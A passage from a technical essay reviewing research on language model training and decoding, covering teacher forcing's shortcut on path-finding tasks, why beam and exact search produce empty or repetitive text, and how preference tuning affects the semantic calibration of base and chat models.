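Both the quadratic bound and LeCun's formula can apply to a model that is nearly right at each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing sometimes fails to produce such a model. In those cases, checking the output and backtracking cannot help, because the model has not learned a good plan to return to.

Their test is a path-finding task. Several separate paths of equal length lead out from a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the nodes from start to goal. Only one connection leads into each node, so a model could easily trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse.

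Teacher forcing lets the model take a shortcut. It can predict the fourth node, for example, by finding the connection that leads out of the true third node, which is already in its context. This works for every node except the first one after the start, where the model has to choose between paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned it, the later nodes no longer train the model to trace paths backwards. The model would have to learn the whole chain of steps from predicting the first node alone, with no training signal for getting part of the chain right.

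Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models found the right path on 48% to 50% of new graphs with two paths and 19% to 20% of those with five, the rates expected from guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path correctly at least 96% of the time on these graphs and on graphs with ten paths. Errors barely accumulated even on paths of length 40.

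Two changes to training show that the task is learnable. When the models had to write the path backwards, accuracy rose to 96–100% on the same graphs. The other change hid the true path and required the model to predict all its nodes from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then reached 99% with five paths but scored zero with two paths of length 20, and the smaller models mostly failed.

Later work supports the diagnosis but does not establish a single best remedy. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that training models to predict several future tokens at once improved their performance on path-finding and on some logic and arithmetic puzzles. They also proved that a simplified transformer trained this way learns to start at the goal and trace the path backwards. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language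 Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, where training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), transformers can represent a solution, but whether they can learn one by teacher forcing remains an open question.

The failure is therefore not due to misspecification. It also does not contradict the theorem of Foster and colleagues, because 200,000 examples are far too few for their bound to constrain a network as large as GPT-2 Large. Many of its parameter settings fit every training graph but fail on new ones. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the problem to optimisation, because next-token training fails on the task even with sufficient data.

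The task also shows that a serious failure can have little effect on the average loss. A model could give each of two first nodes a 50% probability and then follow the chosen path perfectly. Half its answers would be wrong, but it would be calibrated, and its loss over a 20-node path would be only 0.69 nats, or 0.035 per token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories contain traps of this kind. A novelist may choose a secret before writing the scenes that depend on it, but a model can learn to predict the revelation from the scenes already in its context, without learning to plan those scenes. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation.

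### What the view predicts for real models

If imperfect learning is the root cause, more data, larger networks or better optimisation should improve generated text by helping models fit human text better, even without training on their own output. Training on a model's own output should help mainly when it changes what the model optimises or teaches it something the original data did not. Experiments on whether models recover from their own mistakes are also relevant, but poor recovery alone would not refute this view, because the view's guarantee already allows for it.

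Models trained on web text are probably misspecified. The basic reason, according to Rohatgi and colleagues, is that a network of limited capacity has to represent the distribution of all text on the internet. A limited context window adds to the problem when a passage depends on earlier text outside it. Web pages also contain the results of long calculations, such as the prime factors of large numbers, which a fixed network may be unable to compute in its single pass per token.

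The size of the misfit matters as much as its existence. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their measure is meaningful for language models if even the best available model is far from the truth. For a document of several thousand tokens, that model's squared distance from the truth may be close to the maximum of 2, and multiplying it by T then gives no information. The theorems are consistent with quality falling quickly, slowly or not at all over such a document, so only measurements on real models can show whether and how fast it falls.

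## The view that the most probable text is the wrong target

A closer fit to human text improves what a model writes by plain sampling, which draws text at random. It may do little for greedy and beam search, which look for highly probable text. Both approximate maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which finds the mode, the single most probable text under the model. On a third view of miscalibration, the mode is a bad target because it can be empty or repetitive even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

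### The typical set

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is 161 times less probable than that. But there are 38,760 such sequences, and together they have a probability of 19%. Adding the sequences with 13 or 15 heads brings the total to 53%.

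The typical set is the large group of individually improbable sequences from which nearly all samples come. As sequences get longer, a larger share of samples falls in this set. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the chance that between 65% and 75% of flips are heads is 53% for 20 flips, 77% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

One can also define the typical set by information, which is the negative log probability of a sequence. Typical sequences are those whose information is close to the entropy, the average information of a sample. The entropy of 20 flips is 12.2 nats. A sequence with 14 heads contains exactly this amount, while one with 20 heads contains only 7.1 nats.

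A text, like a sequence of coin flips, is a long series of choices, most of which could have gone otherwise. This explains why a sampler almost never returns the most probable text, but not why that text should be bad, since 20 heads in a row is unusual but has nothing else wrong with it. The first evidence that the most probable texts are also bad came from machine translation.

### Wider and exact search in translation

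Translation systems traditionally used beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step. In the statistical systems that preceded neural networks, keeping more of them (a wider beam) usually led to more probable and better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this did not hold for neural systems. Across eight language pairs, quality almost always fell once the beam passed a certain width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. The main reason was that wide beams produced shorter translations. Adjusting scores for length raised the best achievable quality for five of the eight pairs, but very wide beams still reduced quality.

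*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a more extreme case. Widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000 lowered its BLEU score by more than 20 points. The output had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% of the translations were empty because the system produced the stop token first. Adding a tuned bonus for each word restored most of the lost BLEU score.

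Even a beam of 1,000 can miss the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true mode of an English-to-German system's output for each of 2,169 sentences. There are too many possible translations to check one by one, so their method starts with the translation that beam search found and explores alternatives word by word. It abandons a partial translation as soon as its probability drops below that of the best complete one so far, because additional tokens can only lower the probability further.

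The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of 10 and 29.3 for greedy search. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and these misses kept its output usable. The most probable translation was empty more often for longer sentences, and for almost every sentence above 40 tokens.

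*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which the most probable translation is empty. The source is a Chinese headline about a bomb that killed four people at a Thai tourist site. The translation system gives the empty text a log probability of −7.91, or about one chance in 2,700. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", gets −9.60, or about one in 15,000. Sampling from the system would rarely produce the empty text, which ranks first only because the system divides the rest of its probability among a great many wordings.

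Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they argue is biased towards short output. They also argue that translation systems work only because beam search makes the right number of mistakes. Some of their evidence supports this. With a stronger system, the most probable translation was empty for only 25.8% of sentences. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still too short.

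Another of their experiments suggests that the probabilities are sound among texts of equal length. For the roughly half of the test set where exact search was fast enough, they found the most probable translation with the same length as the human one. These translations scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. The comparison favors exact search, which was given the correct length in advance, but it shows that highly probable translations are not always bad.

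### The likelihood trap in open-ended text

The usual problem in open-ended generation is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options.

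| Text | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The text from greedy and beam search was much more predictable than human writing, and much of it repeated itself in loops. In one example, a beam width of 64 or more made GPT-2 stop immediately after the prompt, as translation systems do.

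Holtzman and colleagues argue that searching more thoroughly than beam search for probable text would not produce better writing. Human writing has a much lower probability per token than the output of beam search, so a more thorough search would move further away from it. They suggest that this lower probability is a property of language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, so they regularly choose words that a reader could not easily predict. If that is right, larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem.

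Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes across the whole range of probabilities, whereas the results above compare a few methods at the extremes. They collected 100 continuations of the first 20 words of a news article from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with widely different probabilities. Crowdworkers rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". All the continuations had the same length, so a bias towards short text could not affect the result.

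Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern called the likelihood trap. In the 2020 version of the paper, the turning point is a log probability of −58.09, or an average of about 14% per token for 30 tokens. In its examples for a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 is a string of garbled names, one at −86 is a reasonable sentence, and one at −23 copies the prompt.

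Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point, so plain sampling rarely produces such texts. But when Zhang and colleagues compared methods of generating text, raters scored plain sampling lowest. Top-p sampling did best when the settings favoured quality over variety. The researchers also tried a sampler that favoured probable whole texts but rejected any beyond the turning point. It did poorly against methods that adjust probabilities one token at a time, so avoiding texts beyond the turning point is not enough to produce good text.

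### Why a good model's mode can be unrepresentative

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the failures of search are weak evidence about the model. For example, a short mode does not mean that the model underestimates how long translations are. Checking that requires looking at the model's samples. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence.

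The samples had roughly the right lengths and matched human translations reasonably well in their words and word order. Beam search output differed more from human text on nearly all these measures. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the system and test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of source sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had about 1.2 on average.

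The distributions were also very spread out. On sentences from the same source as the training data, the 1,000 samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from a different source, they covered less than 1%, and the beam-search translation appeared among the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of those sentences. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

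They recommend choosing a translation that agrees with the distribution as a whole. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws S samples and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to the others:

chosen text = the sample h with the highest value of (1/S) × Σ u(yₛ, h)

Here y₁ to y_S are the samples and u measures the similarity between two texts. An empty translation scores low because it resembles almost none of the other samples, even if it is the most probable single text. The mode is the right choice only if u is 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else, which gives no credit to a translation that is nearly right.

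On METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples averaged 28.8 across the test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search. It scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). The model's distribution therefore contained information that searching for the mode did not use. But individual samples averaged only 22.4, so an approximate search for the mode, such as beam search, can still beat a random draw, at least in translation.

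Eikema and Aziz's argument also affects the case for exposure bias. Searching for the most probable text produces text with unusual statistics, which can widen the gap between training and generation. According to Eikema and Aziz, researchers had studied exposure bias in translation only with this kind of search. Some of the harm those researchers attributed to training may therefore have come from the search.

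Low probability alone cannot explain bad modes, however. If a model spread its probability almost evenly over a trillion good translations, its mode would be an arbitrary choice with a tiny probability, but it would still be a good translation. For this reason, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) only partly accepts Eikema and Aziz's point and looks for what causes bad modes.

### Whether human text carries an expected amount of information

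One possible cause is that readers dislike text that is too easy to predict. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, start from the idea that people use language to pass on information efficiently and reliably. Text with too much information is hard to process, and text with too little is dull. They propose that text seems human only if its information lies within some margin ε of the entropy of human language:

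H(p) − ε ≤ −log p(text) ≤ H(p) + ε

The true distribution p is unknown, so the researchers used a model's probabilities instead. Most of their published results concern stories written by a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on stories. They generated text with several search and sampling methods, and estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. Five people rated each text for fluency and naturalness. Including a similar test on summaries, the study covered more than 3,000 texts.

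The information content of human stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the model's entropy, while that of the worst-rated ones tended to be much lower. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than those outside that range. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for length. Human and highly rated texts also fell within the range more often than the model's samples did.

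The clustering of human stories is weaker evidence than it looks, because human texts will have an average information equal to a model's entropy whenever the model matches human writing, whatever readers prefer. The ratings are a better test, but they do not isolate the effect of information. Low-information texts often come from greedy or beam search, which tend to produce repetition, so readers may have disliked the repetition rather than the low information.

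Text can also have the right amount of information and still be bad. In the coin example, 14 heads followed by 6 tails contains exactly the expected 12.2 nats, but few people would consider it typical. A passage that is half repetition and half gibberish could also have the right total. Meister and colleagues treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for quality. They add that the formal theory of the typical set does not strictly apply to language models, because it assumes a process that never stops and whose statistics stay the same over time.

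The idea has nevertheless led to practical methods. Aboulalaâ describes typical sampling, which keeps the tokens whose information content is close to the entropy of the next-token distribution. It can therefore exclude the most probable token, which top-p sampling never does. It is less widely used than top-p sampling because it is newer and conceptually more complex. Its threshold is also hard to tune.

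### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues offer a different explanation, which does not depend on what readers prefer. A small amount of bad text in the training data can make the most probable text bad, even if the model learns the distribution perfectly.

Suppose there are N equally likely good texts, and that a fraction ε of the data comes instead from a set of 10 equally likely bad ones. Each good text has probability (1 − ε)/N, and each bad text has probability ε/10. A bad text is the mode if

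ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N, or equivalently ε > 10/(N + 10)

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the mode stays good until a third of the data is bad. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the limit is a bad fraction of about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one text in a trillion were bad, each bad text would be more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good one. A perfect model would reproduce these probabilities, so exact search would always return a bad text, although sampling from the same model would produce one only once in a trillion attempts.

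The problem is worse for open-ended tasks because the number of good texts tends to grow exponentially with length, so each one gets a rapidly shrinking share of the probability. The empty text is a single text, and its probability does not have to shrink at the same rate.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the explanation with exact search on several models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese–English translation system and 28.7% of inputs to a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. They also gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, a base model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it further trained on instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco.

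The empty text was the mode more often for longer sentences, as Stahlberg and Byrne had found. This happened only because the probability of each good translation fell faster with sentence length than the probability of the empty text, which also fell. With LLaMA, most of the prompts that had a non-empty mode were factual questions with one correct answer, which also fits the explanation.

The lower figures for Alpaca and Guanaco fit too, because their additional training data always contained full responses. But the comparison does not establish the cause, because further training may also have concentrated the models' probability on fewer answers, which would make each one more probable. Both models also had other kinds of bad modes. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 of the 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

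If a few bad texts are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should leave a good text as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, under the translation and story models. The results were almost always fluent when the length allowed a complete sentence. For the Thai headline, the most probable six-token translation was "Four people were killed", and the 12-token one added the bombing and the place.

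Exact search was too slow for longer translations, so the researchers trained a classifier to guide beam search towards texts that would end naturally at the required length. With a beam of 5 and the length set to that of the human translation, in 62.5% of cases this method found a more probable text than simply forcing beam search to that length. The translations also scored higher on a learned measure of similarity in meaning (63.9 against 59.9), though an older measure based on matching words showed almost no difference. More probable text was therefore often better when length was held constant.

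The evidence for LLaMA is less direct, because fixing the length would not remove other bad modes such as repeating the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues instead guided beam search with a classifier trained to recognise answers that a separate reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred guided answers on 55.0% of prompts and ordinary beam-search answers on 30.5%. Because the classifier steered the search towards good answers in general, this does not show that LLaMA's most probable answers would be good if the empty and repetitive ones were excluded.

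### How much the model's own errors contribute

A perfect model can have a bad mode, but real models also have errors, so Stahlberg and Byrne's explanation may still account for part of the problem. The standard formula for next-token probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model trained on data with no empty texts would still give the empty text some probability. That probability can be extremely small and still make the empty text the mode.

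Training does little to remove the small probability that a model wrongly gives to bad texts. If that probability is a trillionth, it raises the model's average loss by about 10⁻¹² nats per text. This increase is far too small to measure, but in the example of the scientific abstracts, a trillionth of the probability is far more than enough to make a bad text the most probable one. Better training is therefore unlikely to make exact search safe for open-ended text, whether the bad texts come from the data or from the model.

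Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain how errors in the scores alone can make search fail. Suppose correct partial answers should score Δ higher than incorrect ones, but every score contains random noise of size σ. As the search considers more candidates, it becomes more likely that noise raises an incorrect one's score enough for the search to select it. The greatest useful beam width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², so a modest improvement in the scores can make much wider searches worthwhile.

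They tested three seven-billion-parameter models on 5,975 reasoning questions. When the models' own probabilities guided the search, widening the beam gave no benefit. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps supplied the scores, the same language models and algorithm supported much wider beams. On this account, search would work well if the scores were accurate enough. But the bad modes that Yoshida and colleagues describe would remain even with perfectly accurate probabilities, because a text's probability doesn't measure its quality. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that there are several explanations of bad modes, and these two could each be right about different tasks.

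The choice of decoding method now depends on the task. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarising, where output length is fairly predictable, but not for dialogue or stories. Aboulalaâ reports that beam search had largely disappeared from conversational and creative systems by 2026.

### Why search repeats and sampling rambles

The 10 bad texts in Yoshida and colleagues' example are low-entropy noise, as are empty answers and copies of the prompt. The combined probability of such texts is small, so sampling rarely produces them. But there are so few of them that each can be more probable than any good text, and search finds them because it compares texts individually.

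High-entropy noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection would make ten spelling errors per story on average and produce an error-free story only about once in 38,000 samples. But a search for the most probable story would return one with no errors, because at every word the correct spelling is more likely than any particular misspelling.

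The same reasoning applies to a model with a 1% chance of a stray token at each step. Most of its long samples are flawed, but if each stray token is less likely than the genuine alternatives, search will avoid them. The same model can therefore produce empty or repetitive text under search and incoherent text under sampling. Both ends of Zhang and colleagues' curve fit this account, with garbled text at low probabilities and repetition at high ones.

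Low temperatures and truncation reduce high-entropy noise, but taken too far, they bring sampling closer to greedy search and its problems. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised repetition from 0.78% to 8.86%.

Plain sampling almost never produces the most probable text, so flaws in that text cannot explain why plain samples are incoherent. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, GPT-2 gave its own samples a perplexity of 22.73 and human text a perplexity of 12.38. A model that exactly matched the distribution of human text would give both the same perplexity on average, so GPT-2's probabilities must have been wrong. It gave too much total probability to individually unlikely tokens, and neither a better search nor a different target would correct that.

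## The view that base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers

A fourth view is that base models usually judge correctly how likely their short answers are to be right, even though nobody trains them to do so. A model can do this and still misjudge individual words, as GPT-2 did when it continued web pages and gave too much total probability to unlikely words. Nakkiran and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They test this semantic calibration on dozens of models and propose why next-token training would produce it. If they are right, calling base models miscalibrated in general is too sweeping.

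### Measuring confidence by sampling

The researchers ask a model each question 50 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The prompt begins with five example questions answered in the style they want. For factual questions, a second language model shortens each answer to its core and groups answers that mean the same thing. For mathematics, a program compares the final results. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the researchers check that group's answer against the reference answer.

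Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 35 of 50 samples, Sydney in 11 and Melbourne in 4. Its most common answer is correct, and its confidence in that answer is 70%. Testing whether 70% is the right level of confidence takes more than one question. If the model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions, its most common answer should be right on about 70 of them. If it is right on only 55, the model is overconfident, and if it is right on 90, the model is underconfident. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all confidence levels.

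This confidence applies to the most common answer, but a reader usually sees only one sample. If the model is calibrated, a random sample on these questions falls in the largest group 70% of the time. That group is right on 70% of the questions, so 49% of samples are both in the largest group and right. The smaller groups hold the other 30% of samples and can be right only on the other 30% of questions, so they add at most 9 percentage points. A single answer from a calibrated model with 70% confidence is therefore right between 49% and 58% of the time.

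### Why next-token training might produce semantic calibration

The loss argument for next-token calibration extends to the meaning of answers. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but only 60% accuracy. One could multiply the probability of every wording of the commonest answer by 0.643 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The share of the commonest answer would fall from 70% to 60%, and the average log loss would fall by

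0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats per answer

A semantically miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. They consider all corrections that raise or lower the probability of the largest group of answers by an amount that depends only on its current probability. A model is perfectly calibrated about its most common answers if and only if no such correction lowers its loss. The proof uses the slope of the loss at the point where a correction begins. This slope is zero for every correction exactly when confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level. Because the loss is convex, a zero slope means that a larger correction would not help either. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, not only by meaning.

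Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that training removes these improvements, leaving a base model with almost none that it could easily have learned. They cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues as partial support. Roughly, after a somewhat larger network is fully trained, no correction that a small network can compute would improve its predictions. They also note that developers stop training language models before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, which would explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

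However, the incentive to be calibrated is weak. A quantitative version of the theorem implies that correcting a calibration error of c may reduce the loss by as little as 2c² nats per answer. For an error of ten percentage points this is 0.02 nats, and for an error of one point it is 0.0002, both far smaller than the usual loss on a single token. The argument therefore explains the absence of large errors better than the absence of small ones.

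A correction is also useful only if the model can carry it out while writing one token at a time. To make "Canberra" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its very first token. Let r be the factor applied to the largest group, and let g be the probability that the answer will end up in that group if a particular token comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected next-token probabilities follow

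new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + r × g)

For example, a model might begin its answer with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "Sydney" 20% and "It" 40%, and three quarters of the answers that begin with "It" might go on to name Canberra, so 70% of all answers name Canberra. With r at 0.643, the multipliers are 0.643 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0.732 for "It", and the new probabilities are 34%, 27% and 39%. The multiplier for "It" is only right if the model can predict how often an answer that begins with "It" will name Canberra.

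A model that can predict the distribution of its own answers can therefore make the correction easily, without knowing which answer is correct. The theorem shows that a small extra computation is enough once the values of g are available, but it does not show that training will find this computation. As a testable rule of thumb, Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to be semantically calibrated when it could easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed.

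### Tests on short answers

The experiments consist of more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions come from GSM8K (school-level word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's earlier models). The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step.

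Nearly all base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four collections when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between a base model's calibration error and its accuracy. A weak model is well calibrated when its samples disagree on the many questions it gets wrong. Wording made little difference, even though the example sentences in the prompt were varied to encourage different phrasings.

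Testing calibration on each collection separately is stricter than testing it on a mixture. A model that was overconfident about trivia and underconfident about arithmetic could look calibrated on the two combined. The theory can explain calibration on each collection if the model can also distinguish between the kinds of question, because it can then learn a different correction for each kind.

A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, to produce the distribution of these answers straight from the question. On held-out questions, they measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the model's real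 one. The models whose answers the adapter could easily predict were also well calibrated.

Most of the poorly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between long and short answers. The smallest model is more informative because, when it wrote full sentences, its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated even without reasoning. This matches the theory's prediction, but it is one case among 15, from one model family and one collection of questions.

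### Step-by-step reasoning

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. For example, if 28 of 50 solutions reach the correct number and the other 22 are spread over a dozen wrong ones, the model's confidence is 56%. If the most common answer is right on nearly all such questions, the model's accuracy is far higher than its confidence.

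Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the model's inability to predict its final answer before it has reasoned through the question. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers that the model could not have given immediately, but this also means that the model cannot adjust the probabilities of those answers from the first token. The same base models were calibrated when they answered the same kinds of questions immediately, so the subject matter does not explain the miscalibration.

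The theory does not predict whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident. A likely reason for underconfidence is that a long solution can go wrong at many steps. Different mistakes lead to different wrong numbers, so no single wrong number appears in enough samples to overtake the right one. Harder problems with one common mistake could produce overconfidence instead.

This underconfidence is less of a problem than it sounds for someone who reads a single solution. If the most common answer is always right, the share of solutions that give it equals the share of solutions that are right. In the example, a reader shown one random solution has a 56% chance of seeing the correct answer. The model's confidence is too low only as a forecast of whether the most common answer among many solutions will be right.

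### How preference tuning changes the result

Companies usually turn a base model into a chat assistant in stages. Supervised tuning trains it on example conversations, using the same log loss as pretraining. Preference tuning then rewards responses that people or an automatic grader favour. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The proof connecting calibration to loss depends on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning.

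Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised tuning, and that version after DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were much better calibrated. In the wider set of experiments, many tuned models were overconfident. When they reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder mathematics dataset.

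*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) supports the contrast between base and tuned models. It tests six such pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and takes each model's confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. It also tests the tuned models without the usual chat format to find out how much of the loss of calibration comes from the format.

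| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning raised the calibration error by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more, although tuning also made the models slightly more accurate. Because an answer letter is a single token, the test measures next-token probabilities. It confirms the effect of tuning but doesn't test whether base models are calibrated about free-form answers.

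*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial chat models with nearly the same method as Nakkiran's group, using 50 samples grouped by meaning. The calibration error ranged from 18 to 52 points on SimpleQA and reached 69 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On SimpleQA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.5% confidence but answered 48.2% of questions correctly. Base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA in the earlier tests, though with different prompts and graders.

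Part of such an error comes from the method. If two answers each have a true probability of 50%, one will usually lead by chance, and the leader's expected share is about 56% with 50 samples and 62% with ten. Wang and colleagues call this a winner's curse and prove that the largest group's share is biased upwards on average. To remove this bias, they also chose the answer from one half of the samples and measured its share in the other half. The calibration errors fell by no more than two points, so the chat models were overconfident even without the bias. The same bias would make base models look slightly more confident than they are, but they were still well calibrated.

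Further evidence suggests that calibration depends more on the training objective than on whether a model has been tuned. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods worsened calibration, and that supervised tuning afterwards restored it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more overconfident. On competition mathematics, every model in its comparison had a calibration error above 30 points.

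Some researchers now use base models to correct tuned ones. According to *BaseCal* (2026), Luo and colleagues choose a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities back in line with the base model's. *BaseCal* also uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned one.

### Whether agreement remains a guide in long answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the account of step-by-step reasoning. The study tested tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Average answer length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across the question sets. Token probabilities and the models' own statements of confidence predicted correctness poorly. Agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated, even though the models had been tuned and reasoned at length, both of which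 should break calibration according to Nakkiran and colleagues.

The two groups measured different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately, so each sample could only accept or reject that option. Their main summary also uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which ignores a constant error. If confidence levels of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% go with accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is perfect although the model is overconfident by 30 points. However, they also report that plots of confidence against accuracy looked well aligned. The result suggests that models can remain calibrated after reasoning on structured questions, but the researchers did not test base models because they judged these models unable to handle the long-form task.

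Agreement can also rise because wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%.

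Because reasoning also makes a model more accurate, the two modes fail on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the increase appeared in all nine comparisons with enough data. Both modes belong to a tuned model, so the finding does not contradict the evidence that base models' errors are scattered. It shows that reasoning does not always scatter errors and that long solutions do not always lead to underconfidence.

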